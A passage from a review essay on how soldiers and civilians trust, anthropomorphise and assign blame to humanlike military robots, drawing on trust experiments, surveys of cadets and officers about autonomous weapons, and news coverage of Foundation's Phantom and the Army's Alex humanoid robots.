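The men were right to take less advice from a robot that gave illogical reasons. De Visser told George Mason University that trust in real teams "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized". A harder case for a soldier would be a robot that interrupts people and goes off topic but detects bombs very well. If the squad stopped trusting it because of its manners, soldiers could ignore a correct warning. The Pepper experiment did not test this, because the robot's manners and its advice got worse together.

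### Whether people forgive humanlike machines

De Visser had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Cohen, Demir and colleagues summarise the research, which he and his colleagues published in 2016, in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. People at first placed more trust in agents that did not look human, but their trust changed less when a humanlike agent failed. Cohen, Demir and colleagues add that the difference disappeared when agents apologised in a humanlike way. Kox and colleagues cite similar results, along with the explanation that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to make mistakes, so a machine's mistake disappoints them more.

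Trust in one machine can fall less than trust in another and still end up no higher. For example, trust in a plain machine might drop from 80 to 55 out of 100, while trust in a humanlike one drops from 65 to 55. Armies would need to know both the size of the fall and the final level, and whether either matches how well the machine works.

Expectations could also reconcile de Visser's two results, because the machines failed in different ways. The agents in the earlier research had automation failures, which people may excuse in something that looks human because humans make mistakes too. Pepper's faults were mostly social, and people may expect good manners from a machine that nods and listens, though few expect them from one that sits still. In Drexel University's account, de Visser similarly says that expressiveness "raises a bar the robot then fails to clear".

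An earlier experiment that Kox and colleagues describe supports this explanation. People judged a robot more harshly than a human for lacking ability, but judged a human more harshly for lacking integrity or benevolence. If people treat a humanlike robot somewhat like a human, they should forgive its technical mistakes more easily than those of a less humanlike robot, and its bad behaviour less easily. Kox's own experiment weakens this explanation, since students judged the virtual robot and the virtual soldier alike, both for an error and for a deliberate choice.

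De Visser's earlier finding concerned agents that looked more or less human, but both versions of Pepper had the same humanoid body. The Pepper experiment therefore shows the effect of moving and responding like a person, and cannot show how a tracked robot would have fared. Neither version of Pepper apologised or admitted its mistake. Ayaz and colleagues want to test whether doing so would restore trust, as the admission of a weak sensor partly did for Kox's students.

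One experiment could test this explanation by having a humanlike robot and a plain one each sometimes misread a map and sometimes talk over a soldier's warning. If expectations explain the earlier results, the humanlike robot should lose less trust than the plain one for misreading the map and more for interrupting. The researchers would also need to record whether soldiers followed the robot's next instruction.

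### Repeated failures over hours and days

Most of these experiments exposed people to only one or two bad episodes, whereas a unit may keep a faulty robot for months. Cohen and colleagues followed 22 teams through ten simulated drone missions of 40 minutes each. The 44 participants came from a university and the surrounding community. In each team, one participant navigated and another took photographs, while an experimenter posing as an artificial pilot flew the aircraft and typed messages in restricted language. From the second mission on, the pilot sometimes gave wrong information or took the wrong action.

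The photographers trusted the pilot less at the end than halfway through. The researchers also counted messages that treated the pilot as human, for example by calling it "he" or asking how it felt. These messages were less common in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, while calling the pilot "it" or "synthetic agent" became more common over the missions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that repeated failures made the pilot seem less like a person and more like a tool.

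That would reassure an army, because soldiers would gradually correct a mistaken first impression of a robot. But the overall changes in language were not statistically significant, and the researchers found the declines only by comparing individual missions. They also counted "please" and "sorry" as signs of treating the pilot as human, though people may type these out of habit. In the last mission, when a simulated cyberattack made the pilot falsely report where it was flying, humanising messages became more common again, perhaps because deception is easier to describe in human terms than a wrong altitude is.

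The order in which people work with reliable and faulty robots may also matter. In another experiment from the doctoral research reported in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) had people work with a robot on four consecutive days. Some began with a reliable robot and others with one that made mistakes, and they later switched. Those who had started with the faulty robot reported more rapport with the reliable one after the switch. Similarly, a unit whose first robot kept breaking down might feel more rapport with its replacement than the new robot's record justifies.

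## Surveys on fighting beside autonomous weapons and on blame for deaths

None of the robots in those exercises and simulations carried a weapon. To learn what would make service members accept an armed robot, researchers have mostly used surveys, which record what people say they would do. The respondents were mainly cadets and senior officers, few of whom had probably worked beside one.

### Australian cadets and fully autonomous weapons

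*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports a survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24, and about a quarter were women. They said how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots at each of four levels of independence.

| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it |
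|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions on its own, under human control | 6% |
| Use force in predefined areas, by preprogrammed criteria | about 32% |
| Use force independently, as a fully autonomous weapon | about 47% |

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon, but their own figures put the share at about 47 per cent overall (48.2 per cent in the Army, 50 per cent in the Air Force and 41.9 per cent in the Navy). They may have counted cadets who were unsure, as they did when they reported that almost 52 per cent of Army cadets were uncomfortable with a robot that used force by preprogrammed criteria. Still, only 13.2 per cent of all respondents were fully willing to deploy with the autonomous weapon.

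Galliott and Wyatt also cite a 2019 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 59 per cent of 1,000 Australian civilians opposed autonomous weapons and 16 per cent supported them. The two surveys are hard to compare because approving of a weapon is different from going into combat beside it. Neither supports the common assumption that young officers will readily accept such weapons.

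The word "robot" may have put some cadets off. Twenty-seven did not want to deploy even with a robot under complete human control, although Australian forces already use remote-controlled gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with such a turret.

The cadets also rated the importance of ten possible benefits and 13 possible risks of autonomous systems. Between 83 and 89 per cent thought reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians was important, but fewer than 12 per cent thought the same about reducing harm to enemy fighters. Only 26.5 per cent thought lower costs were an important benefit. Among the risks, more than 86 per cent rated targeting accuracy as important, 83 per cent safety and 75.5 per cent the loss of human control.

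Because willing and unwilling cadets rated the same lists, the ratings show what the whole group cared about but not why a particular cadet would refuse to deploy. Galliott and Wyatt recommend interviews to find out why. They also warn that if a lieutenant distrusts a weapon, the platoon will probably distrust it too and may leave it behind, regardless of official doctrine.

### What senior American officers trust

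A cadet who refuses to deploy with a robot may be worried about its accuracy, its task or who controls it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, separated such concerns with a conjoint experiment, in which a computer builds each scenario from randomly chosen features. By comparing ratings across many scenarios, a researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings on average.

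In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine scenarios about a large war in which American forces adopted a new military technology that used AI, and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. Most of the officers were aged 36 to 55, and the US military will choose its future generals and admirals from officers like them. Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that the sample included nearly 100 officers and did not represent the US military as a whole.

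The table lists the nine features. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, but the effects below are in points on the original five-point scale.

| Feature | Versions | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes or non-lethal tasks | 0.3 higher for gathering intelligence than for strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.4 higher for maximum than for moderate |
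| Autonomy | Manual, mixed or full | 0.4 lower for full than for mixed |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to 1,000–2,000 | 1.2 lower for the most than for the fewest |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | Lowest when the technology saved 0–2 |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | 0.2 higher for high than for medium |
| Regulation | None, American or international | 0.4 higher for international than for none |
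| Other users | Countries such as China, Russia, France and Israel | No clear effect |

Civilian casualties affected the officers' trust far more than any other factor. When casualties were highest, trust averaged about 2.9, just below the middle of the scale. Trust averaged about 3.4 for fully autonomous technology and 3.7 for technology that shared control with a human. On average, then, the officers leaned slightly towards trusting even fully autonomous systems, although Lushenko stresses their scepticism. They also trusted manual control less than shared control, so more human control did not always increase their trust.

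Their trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system if there was no human to hold accountable. Another would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as how to respond to a crisis. But the scenarios described a technology that an army uses in war, including its platform, its precision and the number of casualties. The answers are therefore probably better evidence of trust in machines on the battlefield than of trust in an AI adviser at headquarters. Lushenko argues that officers weigh similar factors at every level of war, and cites research on senior British officers that supports this.

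In November 2023, Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

That would be worrying if cadets acted on it, but other evidence is more reassuring. Kahn and colleagues describe military participants in later research, including Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), as trusting AI in theory but having a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Kahn's West Point cadets also considered how well an adviser had been tested. A cadet might accept an inaccurate weapon in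 a questionnaire, where the mission's benefits are certain, and still question a particular label on a screen.

### What soldiers want from an armed machine

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues at the US Army's Armaments Center surveyed serving soldiers, most of them American, for *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). They collected answers between December 2023 and September 2024, both online and from soldiers who had just taken part in field exercises. Eighty-eight people wrote about lethal autonomous weapons, and 140 rated statements about robots on the battlefield.

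Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some would use one only if a human gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let it identify and attack targets on its own. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI that detected or watched targets. They expected autonomous weapons to make their units more lethal and reduce their workload, but did not see them as "battle buddies, teammates, or substitutes for flesh and blood fighters".

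The soldiers surveyed were mostly judging weapons in the abstract, so their answers don't settle whether they would treat an armed robot as a comrade. The bomb technicians Carpenter studied also called robots tools, yet some grew fond of their own. Soldiers who reject a robot teammate in a survey could still become attached to one after working with it for months.

Many of their worries, such as weight, battery life, bad weather and malfunctions, would apply to any weapon. They also had demands specific to autonomous weapons. They wanted the machine to tell targets from non-targets, show what it had concluded and why, and let commanders stop it at any stage of an attack. Those who would have to decide whether to use it wanted to try it in difficult conditions, or at least hear from soldiers who had. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the product.

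Some respondents expected that they would have to stay close to the machine and watch it carefully to make sure it worked properly. That would undermine two of the main reasons for using it, which are to keep soldiers out of danger and to save them effort.

In their written answers, soldiers wanted the machine to distinguish friends from enemies correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, and some required complete accuracy for friendly forces and civilians. Yet when the researchers asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its information, the average answer was between 70 and 80 per cent. If the AI's confidence ratings are accurate, a soldier who acts on information rated at 75 per cent will be wrong one time in four.

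The two answers do not necessarily conflict, because the question about confidence covered several stages of an attack. Someone might reasonably take a closer look at a figure that is 70 per cent likely to be an enemy, but refuse to fire on it. Mezzacappa and her colleagues also acknowledge that the average is a rough guide, since there were only 22 respondents.

### Why these surveys say little about humanlike design

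Neither Galliott and Wyatt nor Lushenko varied the machine's appearance, voice or manner, and Mezzacappa's team asked about autonomous weapons and robots in general. Recent experiments with civilians were not designed to test these features either. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer varied how humans and machines shared control in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025). Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy.

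In Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues' *Trusting Robocop* (2019), 200 American civilians watched a video of an armed robot with some humanlike features. The robot, which had a male voice and moving arms, guarded a gate and checked three visitors. The third looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again, and the robot drove him off with a blinding strobe light. Women trusted the robot more than men did. Everyone watched the same robot, so the experiment could not show whether the voice and arms affected trust.

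Respondents who only read about a robot may each have imagined something different. One Australian cadet might have pictured a drone and another the humanoid killer from the Terminator films, which Galliott and Wyatt say many civilians associate with robotic weapons. Some of the cadets' reluctance to deploy with an autonomous weapon could therefore be a reaction to an imagined humanoid, but nobody asked them what they had pictured.

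Mezzacappa and her colleagues also don't list appearance among the soldiers' worries. It could still have an influence, because people can misjudge what affects them, as the Air Force Academy cadets with a robot adviser seem to have done. Finding out would require an experiment that varies the robot's appearance.

Lushenko's results suggest how appearance might indirectly affect trust. Officers might trust a machine more if a humanlike body made it seem more precise, but less if the body made it seem more independent than it was. Both could happen at once, and soldiers' trust would then depend on impressions that might be unrelated to how well the machine worked.

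### Blame for a civilian's death

In the Australian survey, 59.4 per cent of cadets considered accountability an important risk, fewer than the 75.5 per cent who worried about losing control. Lushenko found weak statistical evidence that officers who thought Congress should approve military uses of AI trusted it more, and suggests that such approval may help protect commanders from blame.

Some philosophers fear that autonomous machines will make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a death. A related argument concerns the operator's state of mind, and it has five steps:

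1. The operator sees the machine as an agent, which can plan and choose what to do.
2. Because agents can be responsible for what they do, the operator assigns some of the responsibility for a death to the machine.
3. Responsibility is shared, so a larger share for the machine leaves a smaller one for the operator.
4. The operator therefore feels less responsible.
5. Feeling less responsible, the operator uses lethal force more readily or checks the target less carefully.

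Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested the first three steps in *Hazardous machinery*, but with people who read about an accident rather than with operators. In one experiment, 282 people recruited online read about an armed humanoid robot that walked on two legs. Some read that it had advanced sensors and was better able to recognise people, navigate and act without human oversight, while others read about a less capable version.

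Everyone then read the same story about a raid to kill or capture a terrorist. A commanding officer ordered a technical operator to send in the robot, which fired its machine gun in circumstances that were "not fully clear". The team found two dead men and a wounded civilian girl, who later died. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the robot, the officer and the operator were to blame for what happened to her.

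| Rating | Less advanced robot | More advanced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's agency | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Blame for the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame for the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame for the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The more advanced description greatly increased the agency that people saw in the robot, by about one standard deviation, but increased blame for the robot only slightly, by a third of a standard deviation. Even the more advanced robot scored below the middle of the blame scale, so people on average leaned towards saying it was not to blame.

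Blame for the officer and the operator did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that a robot's share of responsibility reduces the human's, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the published figures suggest blame for the operator might have fallen by as much as half a point. People also rated each party separately, so they could blame the robot more without blaming anyone else less.

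The correlations weakly suggest that blame shifts from soldiers to the robot. People who saw more agency in the robot blamed the operator a little less, and people who blamed the robot more blamed the officer a little less. Each relationship accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences between people's ratings and could also have other causes, such as a general readiness to excuse soldiers.

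The robot was a humanoid in both versions of the experiment, so these results show the effect of describing it as more advanced. They do not show that its human shape mattered, although the headline of the University of Essex's announcement, *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), suggests that it did. In the announcement, Dawtry said that robots "simply made to appear" more sophisticated would also attract more blame. A humanlike body might make them appear so, but Dawtry and Callan did not test this and recommend research on appearance.

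In their other two experiments, they described accidents in places such as factories and hospitals, and called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one accident, a metal rod that the equipment was moving pierced a worker's shoulder. The word "robot" raised ratings of the equipment's agency and blame by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, but did not change how much people blamed the manager responsible for safety.

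The second of these experiments, with 143 people, also measured whether participants thought the equipment could feel anything. Almost nobody did, whichever word they had read, and seeing it as an agent explained the extra blame better than seeing it as able to feel. But in Nijssen's dilemma, seeing a robot as able to feel made people more reluctant to sacrifice it than seeing it as an agent did. A robot designed to seem able to plan might therefore attract more blame, while people might be more reluctant to sacrifice one that seems able to suffer.

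### How Dutch defence staff judged drones

All Dawtry and Callan's participants were civilians. Soldiers might be less inclined to see an agent in a weapon, and Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, expected them to regard it as a tool. To test this, 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence each read about one of three weapons:

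- a drone that a human operated remotely
- an autonomous weapon, with no mention of humanlike mental abilities
- an autonomous weapon that could plan and set its own goals

The weapons' actions and the outcome were the same in each case. Respondents rated the weapon on thought, free will, setting goals and achieving them, and Verdiesen combined these ratings into a measure of agency.

The staff saw more agency in the autonomous weapon than in the remotely operated drone even when the description mentioned no mental abilities. Verdiesen therefore rejected the idea that they would see it as just another tool. But an autonomous weapon, unlike the drone, does pursue a target without an operator, so someone who gives it a higher score for achieving goals may be describing how it works. A higher score for free will is a clearer sign of anthropomorphism.

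Respondents trusted the human-operated drone more and supported its actions more. They also thought it showed more respect for human dignity and made them less anxious, but they judged the actions of all three weapons equally fair. The group that read the plain description of an autonomous weapon had 32 more people than the group that read about the human-operated drone. Verdiesen suspects that some people expected a survey on autonomous weapons and left when they read about an ordinary drone, which would make the groups harder to compare.

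The defence staff blamed the actions of the human-operated drone more than those of the autonomous weapons. This does not establish that autonomy reduces the blame placed on people, because the staff did not judge the operator separately, and blaming a drone that somebody is flying may largely mean blaming the pilot. Civilians who later made the same comparison blamed the autonomous weapons more. Among the defence staff, seven ratings correlated with perceived agency, but blame was not one of them, so their answers, unlike Dawtry and Callan's results, do not support the second step of the argument.

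### From an observer's blame to an operator's conscience

Other research suggests that people do sometimes treat blame as something to divide. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, had participants judge humans and machines in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Blaming the human more reduced blame for the machine, and vice versa. Dawtry and Callan cite similar research on self-driving cars, in which automation reduced blame for the person in the driver's seat and increased it for the manufacturer.

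The amount of blame people place on a machine also varies. ISHN's *A workplace accident?* describes research at North Carolina State University in which people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed the human involved. In the raid, people blamed the officer and the operator much more than the robot, possibly because both had a clear part in sending an armed machine into the building, which makes them harder to excuse.

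These experiments tested how observers judge someone else. An operator has a stronger motive to excuse himself, so he might shift more responsibility to the machine than an observer would. But he also knows what he did and may feel guilty even if nobody blames him. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, an editorial in a research collection, lists "responsibility shift" among the dangers of autonomous systems. But neither Dawtry and Callan nor Verdiesen asked people how responsible they felt for their own decisions or measured how readily they used lethal force, so their results don't settle the last two steps of the argument.

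Observers' blame could still affect a decision to fire if the operator anticipates it. If he expected others to judge as Dawtry and Callan's participants did, he would not expect an advanced robot to protect him much, because they would still blame him almost as much. (A court might judge differently, for example if a soldier claimed to have mistaken a person for a robot.) The operator might even be less willing to activate a robot he sees as an agent, because he may expect to be blamed for choices he cannot predict.

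## The Phantom humanoid robot and its military trials

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, is trying to build the kind of armed humanoid robot that the cadets and officers in those surveys had to imagine. It has sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials and has research contracts with the US military. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, envisions a ground force of hundreds of thousands of humanoids, according to a June 2026 BBC article that Hiru News republished.

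Many of the claims about Phantom come from Foundation, which has been seeking $500 million from investors, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. Government statements are sometimes more modest. In August 2026, Pathak told Fox News Digital that the company was talking to "almost all national security government bodies", including the Department of Homeland Security. In the same article, *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), a department spokesperson said the department had no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation. Both statements can be true, because Foundation could hold talks or give demonstrations without having a contract.

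### What is humanlike about Phantom

The Phantom MK1 is about the size of a grown man, at 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 metres) and 176 pounds (80 kilograms), according to Sacra's *Foundation*, a profile for investors. It has two legs, two arms with hands, and a dark visor instead of a face. Phillips and de Visser associate faces with feelings and limbs with physical ability, so soldiers might credit Phantom with strength more readily than with fear or kindness. If it ever advises soldiers, a voice may matter more than its limbs, since Holbrook's participants deferred to a talking machine with cameras about as often as to a talking humanoid.

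The robot can do much less than its body suggests. According to Even Chen's *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* (2026), a BBC investigation in June 2026 described the MK1 as still under development. The table compares the MK1's limits with Foundation's targets for its successor, the MK2. The load figures come from eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*, and the plan for wrists comes from Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*.

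| | Phantom MK1 | Targets for the MK2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The robot the BBC saw ran without an internal battery | About six hours on a battery |
| Water and dust | Not sealed | Better protection |
| After a fall | Cannot get up on its own | Gets up on its own |
| Hands | Limited grip and movement | More capable, with wrists |
| Load | About 20 kg | About 40 kg |

On 23 November 2026, a Russian technology site published *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов*, in which Antipov (2026) reported that Foundation had created a machine for the harshest conditions and that mass production was being prepared. Building the machine goes further than announcing it, but doesn't show that the robot meets the targets in the table.

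The MK1's inability to get up after a fall could affect soldiers' safety more than any humanlike feature. If the 80-kilogram robot trips in a doorway, it blocks the way, and someone may have to drag it clear under fire. An onlooker might think the soldiers did this out of affection for the robot, when they only needed to clear the doorway.

### The contracts and the trials in Ukraine

In April 2026, Semafor reported that Foundation had made a $24 million deal with the Pentagon. The BBC described research contracts to pilot the technology, and Robotics Press' *Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Combat Robot Unveiled* describes $24 million as the total from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The deal was therefore not a single order for robots. One of the awards allows the services to give Foundation follow-on work without a competition. In September, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting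 Downright Terrifying* of a recent $24 million contract, which was probably the same money.

Mike LeBlanc, the company's president and a former US Marine, has since given a higher figure of over $70 million in contracts and other funding from the military, according to Even Chen. This total is LeBlanc's own claim and includes awards to a company that Foundation bought.

Descriptions of the American work also differ. The Next Web reports that the contracts are for testing robots that breach enemy positions, while eWeek mentions logistics and inspection. Pathak told the BBC that the US pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them. These accounts may be compatible, since a robot could help soldiers breach a position without firing, for example by opening a door or carrying equipment.

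Officials award research contracts to find out whether a machine is useful, so such a contract does not mean they have found it useful. Foundation's political connections also make it harder to treat its contracts as a judgment of the robot. Eric Trump, a son of the US president, holds shares in the company and became its chief strategic adviser in March 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". Eric Trump's spokesperson said that he takes no part in negotiating government contracts, and LeBlanc denied that his involvement had helped to win them.

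Foundation sent two MK1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026. The company tested them for picking up supplies in combat zones, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, and other reports say it also tested them for reconnaissance. The BBC reported that the trials also involved weapons, and Pathak confirmed that "weaponisation" was part of the testing. That could mean anything from holding an unloaded rifle to shooting at targets on a range, and it is not evidence that a Phantom has fired at a person.

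Robotics Press overstates the Ukrainian trials of two robots by calling them a "frontline deployment". A unit deploys a robot when it depends on it for a mission, and the MK1 would be hard to depend on because it needs outside power and protection from rain. Semafor reported in April that Foundation wanted to "validate this year and scale next year", and The Next Web reported that the company wanted robots on American front lines within 18 months. Foundation's production target is at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 according to Humanoid.guide, and 50,000 robots by 2027 according to The Next Web's article on the company's finances.

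### The talks with Israel

In November 2026, several outlets reported that Israel might send Phantoms into tunnels in the Gaza Strip. The reports came from an interview LeBlanc gave to the Financial Times, which Even Chen summarises. LeBlanc said he had met senior Israeli officers for preliminary talks in September and toured tunnels in Gaza with an MK1. He also said Foundation was in direct talks with the chief of staff about supplying up to 1,000 robots. They would scan tunnels, find tripwires and disarm booby traps, and the company was exploring combat missions for later.

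The Israeli military referred the newspaper's questions to the Defence Ministry, which declined to comment. The Telegraph went further than the Financial Times, reporting that Israel was expected to buy up to 1,000 robots. But as of 12 November, neither side had published a contract, an order or a delivery date. Even Chen's report gives only LeBlanc's account of the tunnel tour, which was at most a demonstration.

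The price is also uncertain. The Telegraph put it at about $150,000 per robot, while Reuters reported that the US military pays about $300,000. A thousand robots would therefore cost between $150 million and $300 million, at least twice the funding LeBlanc says the US military has provided so far.

Israel already has robots for this work. Israel Hayom (2025) describes how Roboteam's MTGR, a small tracked robot, searched Hamas tunnels for hidden openings and explosive traps and set up communication networks there. In April 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that combat engineers were sending robots into Hezbollah's tunnels in Lebanon to take photographs, which helped the engineers destroy the tunnels faster. To be worth buying, Phantom would have to do something in a tunnel that these robots cannot, such as handling a trap that a small tracked machine can only photograph, but the MK1's hands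 are not yet good enough for much delicate work.

### The Army's armoured humanoid

News reports in September 2026 said the US Army was backing a humanoid with ballistic protection. That robot, Alex, has a different maker from Phantom and was built by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a non-profit research institute. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) names the institute as one of five winners of the Army's xTechHumanoid competition.

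The Army opened the xTechHumanoid competition in August 2025 to find prototypes that could work alongside soldiers. Hepburn (2025), in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, announced up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for later work. According to 蕃新聞's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026), the Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026.

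InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) does not list Foundation among the winners. Hepburn's rules excluded companies already under contract to the government for related work, which may have ruled Foundation out, so its absence does not mean that the Army compared the two robots and preferred Alex.

Alex is slightly larger than the MK1, at about 1.79 metres and 85 kilograms. 이 (2026), in *장병 대신 위험 임무…美 육군 '로봇 병사' 시험*, reports that Alex's designers intended it to move at 1.5 metres per second or more, handle 15 kilograms continuously and run for at least two hours. At the minimum speed and running time, it would cover about 11 kilometres, so it could walk at most about five and a half kilometres from its charger and still return. Carrying a load over rough ground would probably reduce that distance.

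TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) describes "hybrid" control, in which AI and a human share the work, and says the robot looks like an early Terminator.

### Legs and hands against wheels and drones

The engineering argument for a humanoid is that people built stairs, doors, ladders, vehicles and rifles for human bodies, so a machine with a similar body could use them without alterations. Sacra presents this as an advantage of Phantom because its owner does not have to modify a building first. LeBlanc gives the example of a soldier who must open a door without knowing whether a gunman is behind it. A robot of human height with working hands could open the door instead.

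Hands also matter for using weapons. To arm a tracked robot, engineers usually mount one gun on it, with motors to aim and a device to pull the trigger. A humanoid with good hands could in principle pick up whatever rifle the squad had, reload it, then put it down and drag a wounded soldier to safety. Foundation intends the MK2's wrists to help it fire weapons. But a hand must sense when an object slips and judge how hard to squeeze. This is still difficult enough that the Army gave one of its five awards to a maker of fingertip sensors.

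Stairs are a weaker reason for a human shape, since the four-legged Spot climbed them at West Point and a small drone can fly up them. In *Przyszłość wojny właśnie dostała nogi. Armia USA wybrała robota-żołnierza do najgorszych misji*, the Polish technology journalist Łysoń (2026) makes the general case against humanoids, which is that wheels are simpler than legs, tracks are tougher, and an army can mount a weapon on a much less complicated machine. Until recently, he expected that military humanoids would never become real equipment.

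Balance is one reason for the extra complexity. A tracked robot stays upright with its power off, but a robot on two feet has to keep its weight above a small area and correct itself whenever the ground shifts, a person bumps into it or its rifle recoils. Engineers have made great progress with walking and running. *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) describes a humanoid that ran 100 metres in Beijing faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A sprint lasts only seconds on a flat, dry track, so this result shows little about how a humanoid would manage a long patrol through rubble.

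Energy may be the harder problem. Two of the five winners in the Army's competition make power systems, and only one makes a complete robot. 蕃新聞 reports that the military group behind the competition plans to work next on power and energy limits that could affect the use of humanoids in operations. Better batteries alone would not give humanoids an advantage, because they would also help wheeled robots.

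Cost is another reason for commanders to choose simpler machines. For $300,000, an army could buy several hundred of the small explosive drones that Ukrainian forces use. Foundation hopes eventually to make a Phantom for less than $20,000, and losing one would then matter much less. Until then, an officer might hold one back solely because of its price, and a researcher would have to rule out that motive before attributing the decision to attachment.

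The case for Phantom is therefore strongest inside buildings when one machine must do several jobs that need hands. It is weak for scouting or attacking in the open, where drones are cheaper and faster. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) reports a broader argument from supporters that humanoids could take over dangerous work and reduce human casualties. But this argument applies to robots in general, and tracked robots have been doing such work for two decades.

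Pathak adds that China is developing humanoids and the West must keep up. There is good evidence for the first claim. According to TechSpot, Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and other documents, and found that China was accelerating research into military humanoids and planning to use them in war. That research makes competition more likely, although both countries could be investing in a poor design. In October, Terrill still described the United States as "a long way off from mass-producing Terminators".

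### Who decides to fire

The American pilot program does not include firing, so for now questions about Phantom's use of force mainly concern Ukraine and later models. Robotics Press, which does not speak for Foundation, describes the MK1's control as "human-in-the-loop". For a weapon, this normally means a person must approve an attack before the machine carries it out.

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If an operator chose a target and Phantom only aimed and fired at it, the directive would treat the robot as a semi-autonomous weapon. If Phantom selected targets itself, senior officials would normally have to review it before formal development and again before the military fielded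 it. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review and allows a waiver in urgent cases. It binds only the US Department of Defense, so it would not govern how Ukrainian or Israeli forces used a Phantom they had acquired.

Keeping a person in charge of the robot depends on communication. Robotics Press points out that jamming in Ukraine routinely cuts radio links, and earth and concrete can do the same in a tunnel. A robot that loses its link can be designed to stop and wait, which may leave the soldiers behind it exposed, or to continue on its last orders. If those orders allow it to find and shoot enemies, it becomes an autonomous weapon that nobody can call back while the link is down.

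An operator with a working link may still judge carelessly. Suppose Phantom opens LeBlanc's door, its software marks a figure inside as a gunman, and the operator outside has two seconds to approve the shot. This decision resembles the one Holbrook's participants faced, with the added pressure that the robot may be about to lose a fight. An operator who sees the robot as a comrade might fire to protect it, even though the figure threatens no human.

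Semafor reports that Foundation plans front-line deployments in places away from civilians, which would prevent some of the worst mistakes. But a person behind a closed door in a house may be a civilian who has not managed to leave. Foundation would need a stricter standard for identifying people in houses than in trenches without civilians, and a soldier who had learned to trust the robot in the trenches might trust it just as much in a house.

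### How soldiers respond to Phantom

Even Chen's account of the trials has no data on how soldiers treated the robot, only on what it can do and how Foundation wants to use it. Pathak's and LeBlanc's forecasts are no substitute for that data, since both men are selling the machine. The trials still offer a chance to compare how crews use a Phantom and a tracked robot in the same kinds of building. To isolate the effect of the human shape, the two robots would have to be similar in price and reliability, and the MK1 and an ordinary tracked robot are not.

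A soldier who worked with an MK1 would probably learn its weaknesses first. It has a body like his own but cannot stand up after a fall or go out in the rain. That might make him protective of the robot, as the technicians in Iraq were of theirs, or impatient enough to leave it in the truck. Soldiers might respond differently to a more capable MK2, so a study of the MK1 would not settle how they would treat the MK2.

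## Should military robots look like humans?

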